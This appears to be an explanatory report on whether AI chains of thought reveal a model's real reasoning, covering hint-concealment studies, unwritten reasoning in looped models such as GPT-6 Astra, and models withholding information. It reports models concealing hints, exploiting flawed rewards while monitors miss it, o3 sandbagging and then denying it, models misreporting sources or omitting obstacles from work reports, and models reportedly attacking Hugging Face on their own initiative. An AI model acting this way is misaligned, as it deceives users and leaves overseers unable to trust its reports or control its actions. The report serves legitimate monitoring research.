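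Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed a chain of thought to decode a hint that involved multiplying large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed one. Models usually wrote out these calculations even when they didn't have to. Dhoot and colleagues point out that writing them out seems to be a habit, which training could remove.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports a larger test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a hint to the answer. One hint gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers, with no options to choose from, so the models couldn't succeed by guessing. If a model solved a problem with the hint, it had almost certainly used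 it.

METR's strict standard required the model to acknowledge the hint, while its relaxed standard also accepted reasoning that showed the main steps of decoding it. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This fails the strict standard because the dream is made up, but passes the relaxed one because the calculation is there. Models often failed the strict standard even with complex hints. But in 21,272 runs with hints that required a chain of thought, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

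METR also had o3 judge from the chain of thought whether a model had used a hint, without showing o3 the hint. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where a hint was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. The detection rate was about 99% even for hints that were easy to use silently. A chain of thought can therefore be useful for oversight even when it leaves out the hint.

Two features of METR's experiment made detection easier than it might be elsewhere. The models normally ignored most of the hints, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them use hints reliably, and it acknowledges that this may have made them mention hints more often. The problems were also too hard for the models to solve without the hints, so a chain of thought that reached the right number without a valid solution was suspicious. A film recommendation or advice about clothes doesn't require a proof, so it can't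 be checked for a missing one.

### Necessary reasoning that leaves out the reason

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found cases in which the argument from necessity fails. In one task, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B diagnosed a patient with one of ten thyroid conditions, based on 22 attributes such as age, sex and laboratory values. The researchers counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it. In those cases, the model can't have known the answer in advance and written an argument to fit.

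To measure the influence of an attribute, they deleted the sentence containing it and sampled at least 1,000 new chains of thought. They then calculated

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it. Suppose the model is right in 50% of runs when given the patient's sex and in 40% without it. R is then 0.2, so the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses made with it. If only 2% of the chains of thought behind those diagnoses used the patient's sex, then at most a tenth of the diagnoses it influenced came with reasoning that used it.

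The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either one in its chain of thought. It sometimes repeated the patient's details at the start, but the researchers counted an attribute only if the model later used it in its reasoning. A second medical task showed similar omissions for age and sex.

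To test whether the model took an attribute such as the patient's sex into account only at the end, after reasoning in writing about the laboratory values, the researchers took chains of thought written without the attribute and added it at the point where the answer had settled. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come earlier, by changing the reasoning as the model wrote it, even though the text did not state that influence.

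These results are compatible with those of Emmons and METR, because the studies tested different kinds of influence. Decoding a hint about Latin characters takes several steps, which appear in the text, whereas a patient's sex can slightly affect many steps without any step being about it. Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become reliable when what an observer is looking for itself requires a long stretch of reasoning. Secretly planning to sabotage a project would probably require that much reasoning, but guessing a user's gender, as ChatGPT did with Viégas, would not.

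The study covered only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters. The calculation applies to groups of answers, so it can't show that a patient's sex influenced any particular diagnosis. It also doesn't penalise false claims of influence, so a model could get a perfect score by declaring every attribute important. Still, the study refutes the general claim that a chain of thought reveals the reasons for an answer whenever the model needs that chain of thought to reach the answer.

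### Can researchers measure faithfulness?

The figures in this section depend on a judge deciding whether a text acknowledges an influence, and judges disagree. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The Redwood researchers could not reproduce Chen's results for DeepSeek-R1 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, because the chains of thought seemed far more faithful than Chen had reported. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same texts, the rate was close to Chen's. Some of the apparent progress since 2025 may therefore come from a change of judge.

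The hint test also covers only cases in which the answer changes. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67 to 76% of cases despite a misleading hint, and that many also failed to mention the hint in those cases. This omission is harder to interpret, because a hint that didn't change the answer may not have influenced it.

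Other methods don't need a hint. One removes the steps of a chain of thought one at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. The idea is that the steps of a faithful chain of thought should matter. Angdembay and colleagues compared this score with the judgements of people who had labelled chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The table shows how often each method rated an unfaithful text as more suspicious than a faithful one, so guessing would give 0.5:

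| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Knowing only whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |

Removing steps did worse than guessing at identifying faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, so its answer hardly changes, while a rationalisation may depend more closely on its exact wording. They cite a 2026 study by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues in which related methods also scored below chance. That study used cases constructed so that the researchers knew which texts were faithful. This matters because human readers can't see a model's computation, so their labels may also be wrong.

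The last row of the table also suggests that a method can seem to detect unfaithfulness when it mostly detects wrong answers, since 69% of the unfaithful texts in this collection led to wrong answers. Among texts with wrong answers, none of the automatic scores did measurably better than chance, and only the judge model still worked to some extent.

This link between unfaithfulness and mistakes may not hold in general. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured unfaithfulness as how much each step depends on earlier text beyond what it logically needs. They found that it had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with correctness, but was consistently higher when the model was uncertain. Comparing the concepts active inside a model with and without a chain of thought doesn't establish whether the written reasoning is faithful either. Wang, Wang and colleagues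 (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found that the overlap between the two sets of concepts barely predicted how much those concepts affected the answer.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all such measures as proxies, because nobody has a record of the model's real reasoning to compare them with. The hint test checks whether the text leaves out an influence, while removing steps tests whether the text affects the answer. The thyroid diagnoses show that a text can strongly affect the answer and still leave out an influence, so a single faithfulness score would hide the difference between the two.

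### How rewards change the reasoning

Dhoot and colleagues compared OLMo-3 at several stages of training to see when it began concealing its use of hints. After learning from worked examples, the model followed 19% of simple hints and concealed this in about 43% of those cases. It often described the conflict, for example by noting that its calculation gave C but the metadata gave B. Training on preferences between better and worse answers reduced hint-following to 15% but raised concealment to 57%, and the model now tended to look for an argument that led to the hinted answer. Final training with rewards for correct answers reduced hint-following to 10% and left concealment about the same.

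Developers can also make a chain of thought less informative by training against it. Dhoot and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that if training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) shows that the reasoning can become uninformative without any such penalty. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the request and one with a reward that contradicted it. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini. In the third, the prompt asked for correct code, but the flawed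 reward went only to code that passed some tests and failed others.

The models learned to exploit the flawed rewards in at least 93% of outputs on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the coding task. Their chains of thought mostly still discussed the original request. A model might reason about staying within the word limit and then write an answer three times that length. GPT-5.6 Luna read these chains of thought and flagged an average of 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward.

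Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models reasoning mainly about what is in the prompt, which did not mention the flawed reward. Training changed what the model did without giving it any reason to write about the change. Real rewards are rarely this flawed, but developers can't check every property of a long answer or a large program, so some mismatch between the reward and what they want is likely.

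Yan and Hewitt had a language model examine outputs and their scores, guess what the reward favoured and add its guess to the training prompts. The trained models then wrote sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". This made exploitation of the reward easier to detect, by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points depending on the measure. Developers do not need to know the flaw in advance, but the language model must be able to recognise it from the outputs and their scores.

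## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

Emmons and colleagues' defence of the chain of thought depends on some tasks being too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Fewer tasks meet that condition as models become able to do more through latent reasoning, which happens in their activations and is never written as text. The amount of reasoning models can do this way rose sharply in 2026.

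### Why models write at all

A language model produces each token in one pass through its layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a step that depends on another has to happen in a higher layer. In a model with 48 layers, a chain of dependent steps can therefore be at most 48 layers long, however many calculations the model does in parallel. This limit is called serial depth. A longer prompt doesn't raise it, because the computation at a later token can use the activations of earlier tokens only from lower layers.

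Writing increases the number of dependent steps a model can take. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again. If a 48-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, its longest chain of dependent steps can run through 48,000 layers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working on a hard maths problem. However, each token can carry only a little information, at most about 17 bits.

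Belgrade's airport is named after an inventor. Suppose a user asks which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in his surname. The model has to identify the inventor, count the letters and find the element, and each step depends on the one before. If the model can use a chain of thought, it can write down the surname and then start counting on a new pass through its layers. Otherwise, it has to finish all three steps in a single pass.

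### Using the same layers again

Recurrent depth raises the limit without any text. A model with this design, also called a looped model, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the resulting depth as

L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

Here L_fixed is the number of layers the model uses once, L_loop is the number it repeats, and T is the number of passes. Ouro-2.6B, a model from ByteDance, runs all 48 of its layers four times, which makes it 192 layers deep. The added depth requires no extra parameters because every pass uses the same ones.

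The idea comes from research on small models. Shibo Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut, trains a model to take its own last activation as its next input instead of a token, which replaces part of the written reasoning with activations. Jonas Geiping and colleagues instead looped a block of layers in the middle of the network. Such a model does more computation before each token and can still write as much as before.

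Looping also saves money by reducing computation. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. The Ouro models, which are looped, write thousands of tokens of reasoning on hard questions, so the article is wrong to state that looped models in general produce no natural language except their final answer.

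### How hard a problem can a model solve silently?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, has models solve mathematics problems without written working. It reported its latest results in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for any earlier model was about 6 minutes. These are the student's times, and the model itself answers almost at once. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the Institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

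Researchers call such a figure a time horizon. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used one way of estimating it in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. Greenblatt had models answer maths problems immediately, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to this human time, which one can write as

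p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person would need, *k* sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time.

The Institute had tested Astra before its release and estimated about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the model, quotes the Institute's warning that contamination may have inflated this estimate. Contamination means the training text contained the test problems, so the model could remember answers instead of working them out.

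*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), an independent estimate, shows how much such figures depend on assumptions. The researchers tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks. It scored 98% or more on ten of them, so the data hardly showed where it begins to fail. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. With only three imaginary sets, the estimate was 43 minutes.

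The researchers settled on a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter on the post objected that Astra might solve about half of the real tasks lasting two to four hours, and that it may have no well-defined horizon. The fitted curve is also very shallow. At the 19-minute estimate, Astra reaches 80% success only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half.

The raw scores need none of these assumptions. They compare Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, both answering without a chain of thought:

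| Task | GPT-5.5, % correct | GPT-6 Astra, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 sets, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. Some of the difference may come from Astra's new prompt, which instructed it to answer from "immediate recall". But the improvement on abstract puzzles and competition mathematics is too large to dismiss, and it came sooner than forecast. *Think Fast*, the study that introduced these tasks, had used data up to April 2026 to predict that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

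The researchers also added meaningless text to the prompt, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, which raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by 12 percentage points. In a standard model, such filler doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. Serial depth is therefore not the only limit on unwritten reasoning.

### Counting the steps

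Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, measured dependent steps more directly, with questions like the one about Belgrade's airport. Subramani wrote the questions for the test, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training, and checked that OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning tokens. Each row of the table adds one step to the question above it:

| What the question gives | GPT-6 Astra, % correct | GPT-5.6 Sol, % correct |
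|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube, so the model must first find the capital furthest downstream | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm, so it must first find the longest river there | 62 | 4 |
| Einstein, so it must first find the city of his birth | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra usually failed the last question, although Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer it in under two minutes. So a 40-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't mean Astra can do silently whatever a person does in 40 minutes. A student may spend most of that time looking for an approach the model finds immediately, while a short riddle can require more dependent steps than the model can fit into one pass.

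All these tests measure what a model can do when it has to answer at once. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, so they may do less reasoning silently in normal use. But reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so the tests may underestimate what they could do.

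### Better prediction brings more unwritten reasoning

A developer doesn't have to change a model's architecture to get this effect. Researchers at OpenAI looked for its causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, November 2026). Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its actions, text and other evidence. One cause they identified is how well the model predicts text after its first stage of training. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

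perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token of a text with N tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77. Its perplexity over these two tokens is about 1.7, as if it had been choosing between 1.7 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

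The OpenAI researchers found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between low perplexity and this ability. One plausible reason is that a better model can recall what a weaker one has to work out. A child may find 7 × 8 by adding sevens, while an adult remembers 56 and can use the next step for something else.

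This matters because low perplexity is a main goal of the first stage of training. A company could promise never to loop its models and still find that each new one can work out more without writing it down. But the OpenAI researchers also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. A dispute about one such change had begun two months earlier.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

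On 1 September 2026 the news site *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of its development. Hashim quotes Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

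Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in Astra "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra is looped. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI has confirmed a limit on the depth but has not published the design, and in December draganover still wrote that Astra is "reportedly" a looped model.

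Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI had worked to preserve the monitoring of chains of thought since its first reasoning models, and called strengthening it "a core goal of our current research program". Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which warned that readable reasoning may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the document OpenAI published with the model, in which the company commits not to accept a loss of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it does not specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

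OpenAI's staff accept that Astra's chain of thought is less informative than those of its predecessors, but they attribute this to its greater intelligence rather than its architecture. Pachocki expects the trend to continue. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing".

Critics doubt that general ability fully explains Astra's time horizon. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that a model of Astra's general ability would have a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, whereas the Institute measured 30. Subramani suspects that looping helps more than a doubling of depth would suggest. If a network stores facts about chemical elements in its early layers, a standard model that finishes counting letters in a later layer can no longer look them up, but a looped model can do so on its next pass. Looping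 also carries a whole activation into the next pass, whereas a written step carries only one token. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the jump in Subramani's results better than depth alone does.

Many critics worry mostly about what comes after Astra. Once one company loops its models a little, it can add more passes, and competitors may go further. Greenblatt fears that models will end up reasoning almost entirely in activations. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Greenblatt, who helped investigate, said the investigation relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. A commentator who posts as xuan was less alarmed, arguing that looping a model a few times is much like adding layers, which developers have always done, and that only something like 100 passes before each token would justify the alarm.

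Outsiders can't tell which of these descriptions fits Astra without knowing more about it. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report the serial depth of their most capable models, including those they use only internally, and to have a third party verify the figures. The third party could do this by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture.

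### Does looping make written reasoning less informative?

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested this directly in October 2026. They ran two small Ouro models, which normally make four passes, with four, six and eight passes. The models answered questions from eight tasks with extra information in the prompt, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought mentioned this information and relied on it.

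The researchers scored the results with

monitorability = min(f / R, 1)

Here *f* is the share of successful answers in which the judge found such an acknowledgement. *R* is the minimum share of successful answers that the added information must have caused. The researchers calculated it from the success rates with and without the information. If the information caused at least half of the successful answers, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 40% of all successful answers, the score is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%.

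More passes lowered the score on three of the eight tasks, and only when the prompt told the model to keep the information out of its reasoning. These are the scores of the 1.4-billion-parameter model under that instruction:

| Task | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks, which included health questions and legal judgements, showed no consistent decline.

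If the extra passes had replaced some of the model's written reasoning, we would expect shorter chains of thought or better answers. Neither happened. With eight passes, the smaller model wrote more on average (4,177 tokens instead of 3,745), and its success rate stayed at about 67%. The experiment therefore shows that more passes can change what a model writes about its reasons, but it doesn't show that these models did more reasoning without writing it down.

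The researchers also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 layers twice, with six models of similar size or depth that don't loop. Without any instruction to leave things out, Nanbeige averaged 81% and the others between 67% and 77%. This counts against the idea that any looping spoils the chain of thought, but it doesn't show that looping helps, because the models also differ in their training data and much else. Running through the layers twice doubles the model's depth, which is about the increase that Pachocki described.

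The study gives some support to OpenAI's claim that a little looping can leave written reasoning usable, and some to the critics' fear that more of it would do harm. Neither result can safely be applied to Astra, because the looped models had at most 3 billion parameters and nobody has shown that they can do anything like Astra's unwritten mathematics. Nick Kuhn and colleagues had also reported in September that, in one setting, monitoring was less robust for deeply recurrent models than for ordinary ones. Finding out how much of Astra's jump came from looping would require training two versions of it that differ only in the number of passes, which only OpenAI could do at present.

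## When does a model hold information back?

Viégas and Wattenberg's phrase covers what a system "will not" express as well as what it cannot. "Will not" refers to information that a model could give in words but doesn't, whether or not it wishes or decides to withhold it. For example, a model holds information back if it refuses to discuss something because a company's instructions forbid it, or if it habitually leaves failures out of its reports.

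For the user, it matters who made the choice and whether anything in the chat gives it away:

| Kind | Who made the choice | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | The business that built the product | A refusal, an evasion or a false denial |
| Trained in | The model's developer, sometimes unintentionally | A refusal, or a fluent answer that is false or altered |
| Concealed | The model, or researchers in an experiment | A denial of something the model acts on |
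| Omitted | Often nobody in particular | A report that looks complete |
| Removed | The developer, after the model has written the text | A summary, or nothing |

An open refusal does the least harm, because the user then knows to look elsewhere.

### Confidential instructions

Businesses that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. OpenAI and Anthropic both let businesses keep these instructions confidential, but have different rules for what a model may say when a user asks about the system prompt.

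OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets rules for model behaviour. By default, models should avoid both lies of commission (intentionally untrue statements) and lies of omission (deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth). A business can override this default with an explicit instruction. In one example, a business has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say that it doesn't know, or to deflect, if users ask about the underlying model. The approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred."

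The same document ranks the outcomes when a question touches on confidential information, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing the information. A model may therefore lie to protect an instruction explicitly marked as confidential, but not one that merely seems confidential.

The document ranks a lie above a disclosure because a refusal can itself give information away. Suppose the confidential prompt begins "Never use the word", and a user asks whether the model recognises that phrase. If the model refuses only when a guess is right, its refusal confirms the guess, and the user can continue word by word until they have the whole prompt. The model is therefore supposed to treat the phrase as unfamiliar, and to answer "NO" if the user demands a yes or no. The document applies the same reasoning to dangerous knowledge, such as how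 to combine chemicals into a weapon.

A model could avoid the leak without lying by refusing every question about its instructions, whatever they contain. In OpenAI's examples, the model does this when the user asks directly whether the instructions include a certain word. This is harder with indirect questions, because the model would have to refuse to discuss any phrase that might appear in a prompt. OpenAI expects such probing to be very rare and to come mostly from people trying to trick the model. However, an honest user who asks about hidden instructions and gets a "no" can't tell whether that answer is one of the permitted lies.

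The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets them decline to answer but not deceive. Claude may refuse to reveal a system prompt or to say which model a product uses, but it should not deny being Claude. A business can give it another name and personality, but it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. By this standard, Fred could say that he can't discuss the model behind him, but not that he isn't sure which model it is. The rule makes denials more trustworthy, though a persistent user may learn something from refusals.

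OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the rules for its models, in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five underlying values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. He welcomes a new section under which the model should make its actions legible and flag any evidence that its own goals have gone wrong.

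Another new section addresses a problem close to Viégas's. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. It should also answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context, and users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. If models followed this rule, a user could find out why a list of films looked the way it did just by asking.

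A rule like this can only change what a model is willing to report. It doesn't give the model access to what influenced its answer, and the evidence on introspection suggests that this access is patchy. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models don't fully follow the rules. Training may lag behind a new version of the rules or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and a model may do the right thing in training for reasons that don't carry over to new situations.

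### Answers fixed by training

Developers can also train a model to withhold something from everyone, without any instruction in the prompt. Political censorship is the clearest case. The 2025 *Model Spec* gives examples of how OpenAI's models should not answer a question about Tiananmen Square. In one, the model says that the topic is beyond its current scope. In another, it describes the square as a place of cultural importance and leaves out the 1989 massacre. The second reply is worse for a user who knows nothing about the subject, because they could mistake it for a full answer.

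In 2026, Helena Casademunt, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues studied real cases of this in Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models often made false statements about the Tiananmen protests and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, but occasionally answered correctly. The correct answers are good evidence that the models had learned the facts and that training had taught them to suppress this knowledge. Adding examples of honest answers to the prompt and further training the models on honesty in general both helped, but no method eliminated the false answers.

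Developers also decide in advance how a model should answer some questions about itself. If a user asks which of two presidents the model prefers, the 2025 *Model Spec* recommends replying that it has no personal political beliefs. That may well be true, but a model trained to give this reply would give it whether or not its activations contained anything like a political leaning, so the reply isn't evidence either way.

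Cameron Berg and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's answers about conscious experience can depend on features in its activations associated with deception and role-play. They prompted a Llama model to attend to its own processing and then asked whether it was having any experience. It claimed to have experiences much more often when they suppressed those features, and rarely when they strengthened them. This is a reason not to treat the usual denial as a report of the model's internal state. It doesn't show that the claims of experience are true, since a model trained on human writing can describe experiences fluently without having any.

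### Silent changes to a source text

A model can also hold back what someone else wrote. People who ask for a summary of a document want to know what it claims, even if the claims are false. A doctor, for example, needs a patient's symptoms as the patient reported them.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair had the same structure and wording except for the central claim, which agreed with what models have learned in one and contradicted it in the other. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The researchers counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer, and calculated

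gap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents − faithful summaries of contradicting documents

with both terms in per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the agreeing documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the contradicting ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. This was the largest of the 22 models and training stages tested. The smallest was 3.8 points. The near-perfect scores on agreeing documents show that the models could summarise such texts. On political and moral questions, where the models had no confident belief to defend, the gap was close to zero.

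The researchers counted refusals as unfaithful too, so the overall gap does not measure deception. On safety-related documents, such as those with false health claims, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim 46.9% of the time after training on preferences between better and worse answers. Someone who gets a refusal can still read the document, but someone who gets a reversed summary will believe the document says the opposite of what it does.

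Tulu's developers also published the version from before preference training, which had been trained only on worked examples. It summarised safety-related documents faithfully 90.9% of the time and silently reversed their claims 6.2% of the time. Preference training reduced the share of faithful summaries to 36.3%, while the share of hedged ones rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this training penalises a model heavily for repeating a harmful claim but only lightly for misreporting a source. This fits the OLMo-3 results, where preference training made the model conceal its use of hints more often.

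Asking the models to reason first did not make them more candid, and it widened Llama-3.1-70B's gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. When GPT-4o altered a claim, it typically reasoned about the summary's structure or style and never mentioned the change. Claude usually argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, and its summaries then often presented the document as satire or a thought experiment. With reasoning, only 10.3% of Claude's summaries of contradicting documents were faithful. Its score on agreeing documents also fell to 42.4%, so it was treating true claims as suspect too.

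A model has good reason not to repeat a dangerous health claim without comment, but it can report what the document says and add a clearly separate disclaimer. Gemma-3 27B did this for 24.4% of the safety-related documents. The test documents were artificial and unusually authoritative in tone, so the rates may differ for the texts people normally ask chatbots to summarise.

### A model with a harmless secret

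In a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it when asked. Researchers who find such a case have to work out afterwards what the model knew. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing what secret the model would keep.

One of their experiments closely resembles Viégas's conversation. The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to answer questions about health, lifestyle and similar subjects as if the user were always a woman or always a man. No example stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it from the answers. Other examples trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. When someone asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", the version that gave advice for women replied that it had no information about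 this and could not determine it from the conversation.

Another model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing the word. A third followed a coded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal the instruction. The researchers confirmed that all three used their secrets. The models did far better than untrained models on tasks that required the secret, and about as well as models given it in the prompt.

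A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. Two text-only methods worked best. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model keeping the secret continue it. In the other, they had that model write the user's next message. With these methods, the auditor guessed the user's gender and the coded instruction correctly more than 90% of the time. The gender results combine models trained on women with models trained on men, so always guessing the same gender would have been right only half the time. The methods may have worked because the models had learned secrecy only as part of their role as an assistant.

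The secret word was much harder to recover with direct questions, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results. Adding random noise to the activations or sampling tokens more randomly hardly helped with any of the secrets.

Reading the models' activations also helped the auditor, but less than the best text methods did. A model that has learned to refuse a question can do so without retrieving the answer, so its activations may not contain the secret when it refuses. Reading activations seemed much more effective in an earlier draft of the study, but the researchers then found that training on so few examples had left unrealistically strong traces. They added ten times as many unrelated conversations to remove these traces.

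The experiment shows that a model can act on information it denies having, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The secrets were simple and came from a single round of training. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a person might have discovered them just by talking to the models for longer. A secret that emerges over long and varied training might be harder to find.

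### Unreported obstacles

A model can mislead a user by leaving something out. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare sales figures from five regions and one file won't open. If the agent reports on four regions without mentioning the fifth, every sentence may be true, but the report could still lead the user to a wrong decision.

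OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Since instructions alone were enough, the model must already have been able to mention most of the obstacles it left out. But the omissions may not have been deliberate. A model may fail to mention a missing file because, as with many harmless details, nothing in the request or its training made it important enough to include. The same may be true of models that don't mention a hint they used.

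### Reasoning that the developer removes

The rules in the *Model Spec* apply to the model, but OpenAI notes that the product also contains other layers. One of these layers controls how much of the model's written reasoning the user sees.

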